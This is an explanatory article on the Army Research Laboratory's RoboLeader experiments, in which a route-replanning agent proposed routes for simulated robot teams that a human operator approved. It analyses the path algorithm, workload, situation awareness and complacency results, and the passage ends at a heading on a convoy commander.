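# RoboLeader: Army experiments on an agent that re-plans routes for a team of robots

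## Why one person supervising many robots needs help

RoboLeader was a software agent that proposed new routes for a team of simulated military robots. The team's human operator could accept, change or reject each route. Jessie Chen and Michael Barnes of the U.S. Army Research Laboratory built it in 2009 with Zhihua Qu and Mark Snyder of the University of Central Florida. In *RoboLeader*, Chen, Barnes and colleagues (2010) called it a surrogate for the operator, who would deal with one program while it passed detailed commands to the robots. The researchers wanted to know how such an agent would affect the operator's performance.

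In the first experiment, the operator watched a map of the robots' routes and a small video picture from each robot. The pictures were too small to identify anyone, so the operator had to click on one to enlarge it. Each mission contained ten armed insurgents and ten improvised explosive devices. The robots could not recognise any of them, so the operator had to find them all by eye among unarmed civilians and friendly soldiers. Six times in a mission, an event made a planned route unsuitable, such as an obstacle or an intelligence message about a hostile area to avoid or an urgent one to visit. Operators without RoboLeader had to notice the event and redraw the route themselves. For the others, RoboLeader drew a proposed route on the map, and the operator either clicked to accept it or dragged its waypoints (the points that define the route) to change it.

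Later experiments gave the operator more to do. In *Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, Chen and Barnes (2012) also had the operator reset any of four moving gauges that went out of range and type an answer to a recorded question every 30 seconds. In *The Effects of Level of Autonomy on Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-Robot Control*, Wright, Chen and colleagues (2013) made the operator the commander of a manned vehicle travelling in convoy with an aerial robot and a ground robot. The commander had to keep the three at set distances, change their route when necessary and watch the surroundings for armed people and vehicles. These extra duties reflected the laboratory's expectation that future soldiers would run robots while also keeping themselves safe and talking to their team.

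### Supervisory control and its limits

This kind of work is called supervisory control. A person sets goals for automated systems, watches them and steps in when needed, without steering them continuously. *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles* (Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini, 2010), a review from the same laboratory, lists five roles that the supervisor fills in turn, taken from the engineer Thomas Sheridan: planning the task, instructing the machine, monitoring it, intervening if it goes wrong, and learning from the outcome for next time. Operators in the RoboLeader studies mostly monitored and intervened. In the first experiment, for example, the robots set off on routes that the experimenters had prepared.

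The review reproduces a ten-level scale by Raja Parasuraman and colleagues for how much a machine does by itself. At level 1 the computer gives no help, at level 5 it carries out its suggestion once the human approves, and at level 10 it decides everything and ignores the human. RoboLeader usually planned routes at level 5, though in the convoy it also adjusted the spacing between vehicles without approval.

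Span of control is the number of robots one person can manage. The RoboLeader team started from an estimate by Huadong Wang and colleagues, who in 2009 reviewed studies in which people searched for targets with several ground robots. Wang's group concluded that the gains from adding robots level off somewhere between four and nine or more, depending on how autonomous the robots are and how demanding the surroundings. Chen and Barnes's review with Harper-Sciarini cites higher figures for other vehicles, including an experiment in which people could redirect up to 16 missiles before their performance fell, and air traffic studies that put the limit at about 17 aircraft. But aircraft have pilots, while a ground robot facing a blocked street may need its supervisor to find a way round. The same review notes that people can supervise fewer vehicles when each needs more manual operation. The limit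 depends on how often each robot needs attention and for how long, so it makes little sense to look for one number that holds for people in general.

An operator who switches from one robot to another has to work out what the second one has been doing, and several robots may need help at once. Wright and colleagues summarise research that found people respond more slowly and make more errors after switching tasks, and that preparing for the switch reduces these effects but doesn't eliminate them.

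An agent that takes over part of the work for every robot should therefore raise the span of control. Wang and colleagues thought that for large teams, automating navigation, including path planning, mattered more than improving automatic target recognition. In line with this view, RoboLeader planned routes and left the search for targets to the human. This left a weakness in the case for the agent, because every additional robot still brought another video feed, and better routes do not shorten the time a person needs to look at one. RoboLeader could help with the search only indirectly, by freeing attention that the operator could then give to the videos. Experiments were needed to find out whether operators would use it that way.

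Barnes, Chen and colleagues argued in *An Overview of Humans and Autonomy for Military Environments* (2013) against automating the whole job, because full autonomy would limit tactical flexibility and create safety risks in mounted combat. Chen and colleagues had also noted in 2010 that a commander may have goals that nobody has programmed into the robots, and that events on the battlefield may change the plan. They could also cite work at Carnegie Mellon University, where people who worked with an exploration robot through a "robot proxy" made more accurate plans and understood the robot's capabilities better. That task differed from a military search under time pressure, so the result only suggested that a similar agent might help there.

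### Situation awareness, workload and complacency

The engineer Mica Endsley defined situation awareness as knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. An operator with good situation awareness knows that a robot has stopped, understands that a roadblock is the cause, and expects the streets beyond the roadblock to go unsearched unless another robot takes over.

The RoboLeader studies measured it by blanking the operator's screen five times in a mission, each time showing a question that the operator had to answer from memory. One question was which robot had met the most insurgents; another required the operator to mark the robots' positions on a map. The score was the share of questions answered correctly. This measure is reasonable but narrower than the definition. Chen and colleagues print nine of their questions, and nearly all concern where the robots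 are or what has already happened. The question closest to a forecast is which robot is nearest the end of its route. With only five questions in a mission, each answer counts for a fifth of the score.

Workload is the demand that an operator reports on the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire that participants filled in after each mission. They rated mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance on ten-point scales. They then compared the six in pairs, which determined the weight of each rating in the total. Because the total reflects an opinion given afterward, it cannot show when the operator was overloaded, and two people who did the same work equally well may rate it differently. Partly for this reason, Wright and colleagues added an eye tracker to the convoy experiment to see how far physical signs such as blinking and pupil size agreed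 with what people reported.

Good automation can lead to complacency, which means checking an automated system less than its error rate warrants. An operator who seldom checks an agent that is seldom wrong may be using limited attention sensibly, but complacency is a danger with imperfect systems. In a simulated fault-finding task run by Dietrich Manzey and colleagues in 2008, which Chen and colleagues discuss in their review, about half the participants followed a wrong diagnosis from an automated aid.

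The researchers tracked more than the number of targets found because an agent could reduce workload and still leave its operator worse informed. Operators tire when there is too little automation, but when there is too much they may stop following events and be slow to notice when the machine goes wrong. Wright and colleagues report that designers often recommend a middle level for this reason, but the recommendation does not specify what that level is for a particular task.

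### The simulator and the usual session

The first four experiments, ending with the convoy assistance experiment, ran on versions of one simulator, the Mixed Initiative Experimental Testbed. "Mixed initiative" means that either the human or the software may start an action. The testbed simulated the robots, the town and the people in it, and its control screen copied a unit that the Army Research Laboratory had developed in an earlier robotics programme. The researchers freely changed the screen and the tasks from one study to the next. Scores are therefore hard to compare between experiments, since a mission with gauges and spoken questions is a different job from one without them.

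Each session lasted two to three hours. The researchers recruited people from the Orlando, Florida, area and paid them $15 an hour. Mean ages ranged from 21 to about 25. Participants first took a colour vision test, because the screen used colour to tell the routes apart. They then took tests of spatial ability and completed a questionnaire on attentional control, the skill of focusing and shifting attention. Next, they trained for about an hour, working through slides and practice exercises at their own pace. They had to show that they could carry out the steps unaided before starting the missions.

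Straight after training, participants in the first two experiments completed two missions of about 30 minutes each. Those in the moving-target experiment, reported in *RoboLeader* (Chen, Barnes and Qu, 2011), completed four of about 20 minutes each, and those in the convoy assistance experiment completed three, designed to last 25 to 40 minutes. The researchers varied the order of the conditions so that practice or fatigue would not favour one of them. Chen and colleagues do not mention requiring military experience. The findings therefore describe people with an hour's practice, and a trained crew that had used the same agent for months might well treat it differently.

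### The experiments

The laboratory's internal research fund, the Director's Research Initiative, paid for the first year's work, which Chen, Barnes and Qu (2010) described in *Roboleader*, a two-page paper presented at a conference on human-robot interaction. In the second year, the fund paid for the moving-target experiment, in which four ground robots had to surround a slow truck. RoboLeader also became part of a larger Army programme on the safe use of unmanned vehicles for reconnaissance, which funded the convoy assistance experiment. By January 2011 a NATO working group on supervisory control had chosen the simulation as one of its demonstrations.

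Barnes and colleagues describe the first experiment as a proof of concept. In the second, the imperfect-agent experiment, the researchers deliberately made RoboLeader make mistakes. For some participants it gave false alarms, recommending unnecessary route changes, and for others it missed events that required a change. Its reliability, the share of relevant events to which it responded correctly, was either 60% or 90%. This made four groups of only ten people each, so a moderate difference between groups could easily go undetected. The moving-target experiment came third, although its report appeared before the journal article on the second.

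The last studies examined transparency, meaning how much the agent lets the operator see of its plan, reasons, expectations and uncertainty. These convoy reasoning experiments led to several papers. *The Effect Of Agent Reasoning Transparency On Automation Bias* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2016) examined how operators responded to the agent's suggestions, and a companion paper, *Agent Reasoning Transparency's Effect On Operator Workload* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2016), covered their workload. *The Effect Of Agent Reasoning Transparency On Complacent Behavior* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) examined their eye movements. The laboratory's own report, *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017), appeared in June of that year.

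| Experiment | Year and report | Participants and robots | What the researchers varied | What they measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-and-eight-robot | Run in 2009; 2010, Chen and colleagues | 30 people; four or eight ground robots | Presence of RoboLeader; number of robots | Targets found, mission time, situation awareness, workload, clicks on the video pictures |
| Imperfect-agent | 2012, Chen and Barnes | 40 people; four ground robots | False alarms or misses; 60% or 90% reliability; number of people in the scene | Routes edited, targets found, gauge and communication tasks, situation awareness, workload, trust |
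| Moving-target | 2011, Chen and colleagues | 28 people; four ground robots, with an aerial robot reporting the truck's position | No help; routes to end points the operator chose, with or without a progress display; complete plans | Success in surrounding the truck, insurgents found, situation awareness, workload |
| Convoy assistance | 2013, Wright and colleagues | 30 people; one manned vehicle, one aerial robot, one ground robot | No help; help with spacing; help with spacing and routes | Targets found, false reports of targets, situation awareness, workload, eye movements |
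| Convoy reasoning | 2016 and 2017, Wright and colleagues | Operators supervising a convoy | How much of its reasoning RoboLeader showed | Responses to the agent's suggestions, workload, eye movements |

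## How RoboLeader worked out new routes

RoboLeader was a program connected to the simulator. It read data about the robots and the town, checked whether an event had made any robot's route unsuitable, computed a new one and sent it to the operator's screen for approval. The robots could follow a list of waypoints and avoid collisions by themselves, so RoboLeader only had to supply a new list.

Barnes, Chen and Hill (2017), in *Humans and Autonomy*, call software an agent if it has clear objectives, monitors its surroundings and can generate courses of action. An ordinary path planner, such as a car's navigation system, returns a route between two points, but somebody has to notice that a new route is necessary and choose which vehicle should take it. RoboLeader also noticed when new routes were necessary and chose which robots should take them. For example, when an intelligence message marked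 an area as hostile, it checked every robot's route and picked out the ones that crossed the area.

RoboLeader was not fully autonomous, because the operator had to approve every route. The researchers called one condition of the moving-target experiment "Fully Automated" because RoboLeader chose both the robots' end points and their waypoints, but the operator could still reject or change its plan. Operators rejected or changed 47% of RoboLeader's routes in that condition, according to a journal article reprinted in the Army Research Laboratory's *Autonomous Systems* (2013).

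### The data and the three control loops

The program consisted of an interface, a set of control loops and a path generator. The interface copied information from the simulator into lists. The vehicle list gave each robot's identification number, its planned route, whether it had broken down, and a tag linking the robot to any event that affected it. Waypoint data showed which points on the route the robot had already visited. The area list gave the positions of blocked or hostile places, places that needed an urgent visit, and the zones in which the robots were operating.

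Chen and colleagues note that RoboLeader needed full knowledge of the detected events and of each robot's state. It did not examine the video or infer from a robot's behaviour that a street was impassable. Outside the simulator, another system would have to detect the obstruction and report its position correctly, which the experiments did not test.

RoboLeader had three control loops, each for a different kind of event. The loops searched the vehicle list for tags and skipped any robot without one. They all used the same path generator, but gave it different start and end points and joined its results to the old route in different ways.

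The first loop dealt with blocked or hostile areas. It compared the area with the robots' planned routes, and for each route that passed through it, found usable points outside the area where a detour could begin and end. The path generator computed a path between these points that kept close to the edge of the area. The loop then merged the detour into the original route so that the robot rejoined its old path as early as possible. Rejoining early mattered because the robots were searching the town, and a robot that took the quickest way to its destination might leave many of the streets on its original route unsearched.

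A high-priority area required two new paths. The second loop went through all the robots and selected which to divert, although Chen and colleagues do not give the rule for this choice. It used the path generator to find a path from the robot's current position to an entry point of the area. It then found an exit point and used the generator again to find a path from there to the robot's original destination. The finished route was the streets already travelled followed by these two paths. Because the second path led straight to the destination instead of rejoining the old route, a diversion could skip some streets on the old route. RoboLeader could partly make up for this when a robot finished its route before the others, by proposing to send it to unsearched areas if that would shorten the mission as a whole.

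The third loop produced a route for the forces sent to recover a disabled vehicle. It planned a new path from where the vehicle had stopped to its original destination, then joined that path to the part of the route already travelled. Presumably the recovery team would follow the travelled part to reach the vehicle and the new part to continue from there. Operators in the first experiment probably never saw this loop used, because the six events in each mission were three obstacles and three intelligence messages.

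Keeping the loops separate from the path generator made the program easier to extend. *Roboleader For Reconnaissance By A Team Of Robotic Vehicles* (Snyder, Qu and colleagues, 2010) emphasises this modular design, which let programmers add a component with little change to the existing ones. To handle a new kind of event, they could write another loop and specify which data should trigger it.

### How the path generator chose each street

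The path generator treated the town as a network of street crossings. It began by drawing a straight line from the start to the destination, which stayed fixed as a general guide. It then measured the straight-line distance to the destination from each crossing directly connected to the start, chose the closest one, and repeated the process from there until it reached the destination. If the direct way in was closed, it could go around the destination until it found an open street.

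The straight-line distance from a crossing at (x, y) to a destination at (a, b) is √((a − x)² + (b − y)²). Suppose crossings are one block apart and coordinates count blocks east and north of the start. A robot at (0,0) has to reach (3,0), and an obstacle blocks the crossing at (2,0). There are no streets south of this row or west of the start, and the generator may not visit a crossing twice. The generator would then proceed as follows.

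| Current crossing | Open neighbouring crossings, with distance to (3,0) in blocks | Next crossing |
|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | (1,0): 2.00; (0,1): 3.16 | (1,0) |
| (1,0) | (1,1): 2.24 | (1,1) |
| (1,1) | (2,1): 1.41; (1,2): 2.83; (0,1): 3.16 | (2,1) |
| (2,1) | (3,1): 1.00; (2,2): 2.24 | (3,1) |
| (3,1) | (3,0): 0; (4,1): 1.41; (3,2): 2.00 | (3,0) |

The route is five blocks long, compared with three without the obstacle. No shorter route exists while (2,0) is closed. The second step increases the robot's distance from its destination from 2.00 blocks to 2.24, because (1,1) is the only unvisited crossing it can reach. In RoboLeader itself, the loop for blocked areas could have given the generator (1,0) as the start of the detour and (3,0) as its end. Joining that four-block detour to the first block of the old route gives the same five-block route.

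### What A-Star would add

Chen and colleagues say the path generator is based on A-Star, a standard method for finding shortest paths. A-Star gives each crossing a score, f = g + h, where g is the distance already travelled from the start to that crossing and h is an estimate of the distance that remains, such as the straight-line distance to the destination. The method keeps a list of crossings it has reached but not yet explored, and always continues from the one with the lowest score. It can therefore leave a street and return to an alternative it passed earlier. Because a straight line is never longer than the journey by street, A-Star with this estimate finds a shortest route whenever a route exists.

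The step Chen and colleagues describe uses only h and compares only the crossings next to the current one. This made no difference in the example above, but it can matter at a dead end. Suppose the destination is at (4,0), and a street with no side turnings runs east from the start to (3,0), where a wall closes it one block short of the destination. Another street goes north from the start to (0,1), east to (4,1) and south to the destination, six blocks in all.

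The step rule first compares (1,0), which is 3 blocks from the destination, with (0,1), which is 4.12 blocks away. It chooses (1,0), continues to (3,0) and gets stuck. If it could revisit crossings, it would go back to (2,0), choose (3,0) again as the nearest crossing to the destination, and repeat these two moves forever. A-Star would also enter the dead end, since (3,0) has a score of 3 + 1 = 4 and (0,1) has a score of 1 + 4.12 = 5.12. But (0,1) would still be on its list, so it would return there and find the six-block route.

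The distance already travelled matters if the dead end has a long way out. Suppose a lane leads from (3,0) three blocks south, one block east and three blocks north to the destination. The step rule would follow the lane and arrive after ten blocks. A-Star would score the lane's first crossing at 4 + 1.41 = 5.41. Because (0,1) has a better score of 5.12, A-Star would turn to the northern street and find the six-block route.

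The actual program may have done more than the published description includes, but in their report on the moving-target experiment, Chen and colleagues call the method "a one-step search routine", which fits the simple rule better than it fits A-Star. The weakness was probably minor in these missions, because a regular street grid has few dead ends, many of the paths were short detours, and a person could see the proposed route on the map before accepting it. But the laboratory's reports on the first and third experiments do not compare RoboLeader's routes with the shortest possible ones. The article on the moving-target experiment, reprinted by the Army Research Laboratory, calls RoboLeader's path to a chosen end point an "optimum solution", which the published rule cannot guarantee. The researchers deliberately inserted the mistakes in the imperfect-agent experiment, so those did not come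 from the search rule.

### Surrounding a moving truck

In the moving-target experiment, RoboLeader had to find destinations as well as paths, because the truck kept moving, at about 3 miles per hour. It used the truck's heading and the position reported by the aerial robot to identify the crossings from which ground robots could approach. Chen and colleagues' example has four such crossings, and robots need to block three of them to stop the truck from escaping.

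RoboLeader then computed a path from every robot to each of these crossings and stored its length. With n robots and t crossings there are n × t paths, so four robots and four crossings require 16. It sent the robot with the shortest path to its crossing, then the next nearest robot, and continued until every robot had an assignment. The escape routes took priority, and any robot left over followed the truck from behind. RoboLeader repeated the calculation at a fixed rate, using the truck's latest position each time.

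Assigning the nearest robot first is fast, but it does not always give the best plan for the team. Suppose robot A is one block from the first crossing and two from the second, while robot B is two blocks from the first and five from the second. RoboLeader's method would send A to the first crossing, so B would have to travel five blocks to the second. If the robots swapped crossings, each would travel only two blocks, and the truck would have less time to get away. The experiment was not a hard test of the assignment method, because the truck moved at walking pace and the robots had plenty of time to recover from such a choice.

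RoboLeader used the same calculations to rate the operator's own plans. In one of the conditions in which operators chose the end points themselves, coloured bars showed how well they were doing. Chen and colleagues describe two measures behind the bars. One was the cosine, written as a percentage, of the angle between a robot's heading and the straight line from the robot to the truck. A robot heading straight at the truck would score +100%, one heading 60 degrees away from that line would score 50%, one moving at right angles to it would score 0%, and one heading directly away from the truck would score −100%.

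The other measure was the percentage of the truck's escape routes that had a robot assigned to them. Covering two routes out of two scored 100, the same as four out of four, and covering one out of two scored 50. The score was based on the robots' current plans, so the bar could be full while they were still on their way. Operators had to look at the map to see whether the robots had cornered the truck.

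### What RoboLeader left to the operator

RoboLeader left the search for targets to the operator and had little information about what the operator wanted. The article on the first two experiments describes it as an agent that "interprets an operator's intent", but the published algorithm could take that intent only from planned routes, chosen end points and areas marked on the map. An operator who wanted to avoid a street for a reason these inputs didn't cover had to move the waypoints by hand.

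The published design includes no way for RoboLeader to learn from such corrections, so an operator who moved a route away from a street might find the same street in the next proposal and have to move the route again.

RoboLeader also did not explain its proposals in these early experiments, so the operator had to work out the reason for each new route. This was often easy, because a robot's video picture flashed when the robot met an obstacle, and a sound and a map symbol announced each intelligence message. These signals showed what had happened, but not why RoboLeader had diverted one robot instead of another or which alternative routes it had ruled out. Barnes and colleagues report that RoboLeader gave short written reasons for its suggestions only in the later convoy studies.

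## What changed when the agent made no errors

An agent that takes over route planning could shorten the robots' mission, help the operator do better at the remaining work, such as finding targets, and make the job feel less demanding. One of these gains can come without the others. Better routes can shorten a mission without freeing any of the operator's attention, and an operator who feels less busy may not use the spare attention to search harder.

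The researchers tested for these gains in three experiments without deliberately adding errors to RoboLeader's advice. Its plans could still be less than optimal because it used simple rules to choose streets and assign robots.

### Shorter missions with four or eight robots

In the four-and-eight-robot experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 30 participants to work with or without RoboLeader. Each person completed one mission with four robots and one with eight. The test of team size was more sensitive than the test of RoboLeader because it compared each person's two missions, whereas the test of RoboLeader compared two groups of about fifteen people. People differ in how well they search and how they use a rating scale, and these differences largely cancel out when the same person does both missions.

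Every mission contained 20 targets and six events that required a new route, regardless of team size. The researchers asked participants to search the area as quickly as possible and to do their best at both re-planning and finding targets.

Missions averaged 20.68 minutes with RoboLeader, about three minutes (13%) less than the 23.77 minutes without it. If the agent had no effect, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 13 times in 1,000.

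These times exclude the minutes operators spent changing routes. In the 2012 journal article that the Army Research Laboratory reprinted, Chen and Barnes infer that RoboLeader's routes were more efficient than those people drew, since both groups received alerts about each event. This is plausible, but two other things may have contributed. A robot that met an obstacle may have waited until its operator noticed the alert, and the wait would lengthen the mission time if the researchers subtracted only the time spent redrawing. RoboLeader could also send robots that finished early to areas nobody had searched, which would shorten a mission even if its detours were no better than a person's. Figures for the distance each robot travelled and the time it stood still would help separate these causes. It would also help to know how much of the town the robots covered, because a team can finish sooner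 by searching less.

The operators' other results hardly differed between the two groups. The table gives the means from the 2010 report by Chen and colleagues, with standard deviations (how widely scores spread around the mean) in brackets.

| Measure | No agent, four robots | No agent, eight robots | RoboLeader, four robots | RoboLeader, eight robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurgents found, out of 10 | 6.67 (1.35) | 5.00 (1.69) | 7.00 (2.04) | 5.53 (2.20) |
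| Explosive devices found, out of 10 | 8.33 (1.29) | 7.27 (1.67) | 8.40 (1.50) | 7.00 (2.07) |
| Situation awareness questions correct, out of 5 | 2.32 (0.86) | 1.33 (1.29) | 2.43 (1.13) | 1.19 (1.01) |
| Workload, out of 100 | 67 (16) | 71 (18) | 61 (15) | 67 (15) |

With four robots, operators found 15.4 of the 20 targets with RoboLeader and 15.0 without it. With eight robots, they found 12.5 and 12.3. The groups were so small that the experiment could have missed a real gain of one or two targets per mission, but the observed differences were less than half a target.

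Situation awareness did not differ reliably between the groups either. Chen and colleagues concluded that operators with RoboLeader had not fallen "out of the loop", meaning they had not lost track of events because a machine was handling them. The scores only weakly support this conclusion, because both groups answered fewer than half of the questions correctly with four robots and only about a quarter with eight, which left little room for an agent to make the scores worse.

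Workload ratings over both missions averaged 64.1 with RoboLeader and 69.4 without it. Individual ratings varied so much that chance alone could easily produce a five-point gap between groups of this size, so the experiment does not show whether RoboLeader made the work feel easier.

Team size had a much clearer effect. When operators had eight robots instead of four, they found fewer insurgents and explosive devices, even though the number of targets stayed the same. They also answered fewer questions correctly and reported a higher workload. Chen and Barnes point to a similar result in a 2010 study by Peter Squire and Raja Parasuraman, in which participants won fewer games with eight robots than with four.

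RoboLeader did not reduce this loss. When the team grew from four robots to eight, operators found 2.7 fewer targets without the agent and 2.9 fewer with it. However, the experiment was a weak test of whether an agent can help one operator manage more robots. Both missions had six re-planning events, so doubling the team doubled the number of video feeds but gave RoboLeader little extra work to take over. In the field, eight robots would probably run into more obstacles than four, and an operator without an agent would have more routes to redraw.

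Even with four robots, operators did not find more targets when RoboLeader handled the six route changes for them. Chen and Barnes conclude from this and their next experiment that the number of routes an operator has to edit matters less than how continuously the operator has to watch the display. The timing fits their view, since six changes in a mission of about 24 minutes is one every four minutes, and an operator without RoboLeader could search for targets in between.

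### Fewer clicks on the video pictures

Chen and colleagues also counted how often operators clicked on a video picture to enlarge it. Operators with RoboLeader clicked less often than those without it. Both groups clicked more when they had eight robots, but the increase was larger in the group without the agent. In their 2010 report, the researchers described the lower number of clicks as complacency and recommended further study.

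Clicks on the videos are a poor measure of complacency. RoboLeader did not search for targets, so an operator who opened fewer videos was not leaving any of its work unchecked. The map was the main place to check a proposed route. The researchers had also made RoboLeader fully reliable, so its error rate gave operators no reason to check it more.

The researchers may have meant more loosely that having an agent made people less diligent in the rest of their job. If so, the operators with RoboLeader should have found fewer targets, but they found about as many as those without it. The number of clicks also did not correlate reliably with the number of targets found.

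The operators with RoboLeader might have clicked less for several more ordinary reasons. Their missions were 13% shorter, so at the same clicking rate they would have made about 13% fewer clicks, assuming the researchers counted clicks over the whole mission. Operators who had to redraw a route around an obstacle had a reason to open the robot's flashing picture, while those with RoboLeader could go straight to the proposed route. Three obstacles in a mission could explain only a few clicks, though. Operators without the agent also had to leave the videos and work on the map each time they changed a route, and may then have clicked through the pictures again to catch up.

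A click shows only that the operator switched the enlarged picture. Someone who clicks less often may watch each picture for longer, perhaps because frequent switching wastes effort. Since both groups found similar numbers of targets, this explanation fits the results at least as well as complacency does. In the 2012 article reprinted by the Army Research Laboratory, Chen and Barnes do not repeat the comparison of clicks between the groups or the claim about complacency, but they note that they did not collect eye-movement data.

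Eye tracking, combined with a record of which picture was enlarged whenever a target was in view, would help to decide between the two readings. Researchers could then separate the targets that operators missed because they never opened the picture from those they failed to notice on the enlarged picture. If operators with RoboLeader spent less time looking at the videos and missed more targets because they had not opened the pictures, they were neglecting the search. If they looked for just as long and missed no more targets, they were only switching less. To measure complacency about RoboLeader itself, researchers would have to make it propose bad routes and count how many the operators accepted.

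### Surrounding the truck with different amounts of help

In the first experiment, RoboLeader was needed only occasionally, when one of the six events occurred or a robot finished its route early. In the moving-target experiment, it was needed continuously, because operators had to surround a truck that kept moving, and a plan that was good a few minutes earlier might no longer block the truck's way. Operators also had to watch the video from their four ground robots for insurgents.

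All 28 participants completed one mission in each of four conditions, so the researchers could compare each person's results with and without help. Most were students, and none had military experience. In the manual condition, participants placed every waypoint themselves and moved the waypoints as the truck changed direction. In two conditions with partial help, they chose an end point for each robot and RoboLeader filled in the route. One of these two also showed them bars that tracked their progress. In the full-automation condition, which also included the bars, RoboLeader proposed both the end points and the routes, and participants approved, changed or rejected each plan.

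An operator succeeded if at least two robots blocked the truck's road within 20 minutes. The results below come from the 2012 article on this experiment, which the Army Research Laboratory also reprinted. Standard deviations are again in brackets.

| Measure | Manual | Partial help | Partial help with bars | Full automation with bars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operators who surrounded the truck | 63% | 96% | 86% | 86% |
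| Minutes taken to surround it | 14.19 (5.82) | 8.86 (3.27) | 10.65 (4.67) | 9.70 (4.64) |
| Insurgents found | 46.5% (13.2) | 44.5% (20.5) | 47.7% (20.8) | 43.6% (22.8) |
| Situation awareness questions correct | 76.2% (13.0) | 68.7% (17.5) | 69.8% (20.2) | 71.8% (15.7) |
| Workload, out of 100 | 63.9 (10.7) | 55.5 (16.9) | 59.6 (11.4) | 60.2 (17.6) |

RoboLeader helped with the chase. On average, 89% of operators surrounded the truck in the three conditions with RoboLeader's help, compared with 63% in the manual condition, a statistically reliable difference. Operators also took reliably longer in the manual condition than in each of the other three, which did not differ reliably from one another.

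The times include failed missions, which Chen and Barnes counted as 20 minutes each because leaving them out would have removed many of the slowest people from the manual condition. When they analyzed only the successful missions, the times no longer differed reliably between conditions. The published means suggest that successful operators took roughly 11 minutes in the manual condition and eight or nine with RoboLeader's help. RoboLeader may have made even people who could do the task alone somewhat faster, but the evidence that it prevented failures is stronger.

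Chen and Barnes conclude that RoboLeader is more useful in harder situations, because it helped more with a moving truck than with roadblocks. The two experiments had different tasks and different measures of success, so how much the agent helped in each can't be compared directly. The general idea is still reasonable, because the truck's movement kept making plans out of date, and an operator without RoboLeader had to keep up with it for four robots at once.

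### Why the best plans did not bring the most captures

Chen and colleagues' 2011 report used a different measure, RoboLeader's own score for how well the robots' plans blocked the truck's escape routes. Full automation did reliably better on it than all three other conditions. *Effectiveness Of Roboleader For Dynamic Re-Tasking In An Urban Environment* (Chen, Barnes and colleagues, 2011), a conference paper, accordingly presented the fully automated RoboLeader as more effective at encircling the truck than people who worked alone or with partial help. But 86% of operators surrounded the truck under full automation, compared with 96% of those who had partial help and no bars.

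The two results are compatible because the success rate measured captures, while the score measured the quality of the plans. A plan could earn a perfect score while the robots were still on their way. If the truck then turned, RoboLeader could propose a new plan that covered the new escape routes and earn the full score again, but the robots had to change direction. An operator could have had high-scoring plans for much of the mission and still run out of time to capture the truck.

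The score also favoured full automation because RoboLeader used the same calculation to choose end points and to rate them, so its own plans were bound to do well. A person might reasonably place a robot where the truck was likely to be a minute later, but the score would give no credit for this unless the robot covered one of the current escape routes.

In their 2012 article, Chen and Barnes analyzed the time taken to surround the truck instead of the scores. On that measure, full automation had no reliable advantage over partial help, and they concluded that an agent with less than full autonomy can be just as effective. The later analysis is the better guide because the mission required capturing the truck.

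With 28 participants, the difference between 96% and 86% is three people (27 versus 24). Full automation also came with the progress bars, whereas the most successful condition did not, so these results don't show that full automation is worse. It is fairer to compare full automation with partial help with bars. Their success rates were the same and their times differed by less than a minute, so operators apparently lost little by choosing the end points themselves.

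Operators changed or rejected nearly half of RoboLeader's routes under full automation, so many of the plans they used were partly their own. Chen and Barnes suggest that the main reason may have been flaws in the algorithm, which would make the agent imperfect even though nobody had planted mistakes in it. They found no reliable relation between how often operators overruled RoboLeader and either their performance or their perceived workload. The changes may have made little difference, or good corrections and needless ones may have cancelled out.

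The truck's low speed limits all of these comparisons. Chen and colleagues say the truck was relatively easy to surround because it moved at walking pace. They expect that RoboLeader would have been more useful against a faster truck, because people would have struggled more to keep their own plans up to date. This is likely, but waiting for the operator's approval would also be riskier. In ten seconds, a truck covers 44 feet at 3 miles per hour. At 30 miles per hour it covers 440 feet and may have passed a crossing that the plan was supposed to block. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about which amount of help would be best in a fast chase.

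### The progress bars

The two conditions with partial help differed only in whether the operator could see the bars for the robots' headings and the truck's escape routes. The researchers hoped operators could see from the bars when a plan needed to change.

The bars had little effect. Operators did slightly worse at capturing the truck with the bars than without them. Fewer succeeded, they took nearly two minutes longer on average, and they rated their workload four points higher. These differences are not firm evidence that the bars did harm, but there is no sign that they helped. After each mission, operators answered questions on how useful they found RoboLeader and how much they trusted it. Their answers did not differ reliably between the conditions in which RoboLeader assisted them.

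In their 2011 report, Chen and colleagues suggested that operators could already see what they needed on the map, which showed the truck, its direction and the robots. In 2012 Chen and Barnes added that a separate display may have made the task harder by giving people one more place to look. The screen layout supports this explanation. The map was at the upper left, the bars were below it, and the four videos filled the right half. An operator who learned from a bar that a robot was heading the wrong way still had to return to the map to locate and redirect it. Chen and Barnes recommend building the feedback into the map itself.

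### Less workload, but no better search

Operators in the moving-target experiment reported a mean workload of 63.87 in the manual condition and 58.36 over the three conditions with help. This difference was reliable, but a test comparing all four conditions at once showed no reliable effect. The difference is therefore weaker evidence, unless the researchers had planned from the start to combine the three conditions.

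The reduction of 5.5 points is almost the same as the 5.3 points in the four-and-eight-robot experiment, where the difference was not reliable. The two experiments may therefore agree better than their statistical tests suggest. The researchers could detect a difference of this size more easily in the moving-target experiment because they compared ratings from the same people. In the four-and-eight-robot experiment, they compared different people, whose ratings varied widely for reasons unrelated to RoboLeader.

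The lighter workload did not help operators find more insurgents. Both accounts of the experiment report that the amount of help made no reliable difference, but their figures for the share of insurgents found differ. The 2011 report by Chen and colleagues gives 61% to 64%, and the 2012 article gives 44% to 48%. Neither explains the discrepancy, so the absolute numbers are uncertain.

Chen and Barnes think that operators continued to follow the truck and to judge whether RoboLeader's plans would work, which kept their eyes on the map and away from the videos. Operators no longer had to draw routes, but supervising the agent's routes took about as much visual attention. They changed many of RoboLeader's plans under full automation, which supports this explanation because they had to examine the plans to correct them.

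Situation awareness did not differ reliably between conditions. The mean score was highest in the manual condition, but the largest gap between conditions was 7.5 percentage points, less than half of one question on a five-question test.

The situation awareness scores do not support one of Chen and Barnes's reasons for favouring partial help, which is that it keeps the operator "in the loop". They argue, sensibly, that an operator who chooses the end points has to think about where the truck is going, while one who only approves plans may stop paying attention. But operators with partial help answered 69% or 70% of the questions correctly, and those with full automation answered 72%. The results do show that people can keep an active role without doing worse at the chase.

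### Help for a convoy commander

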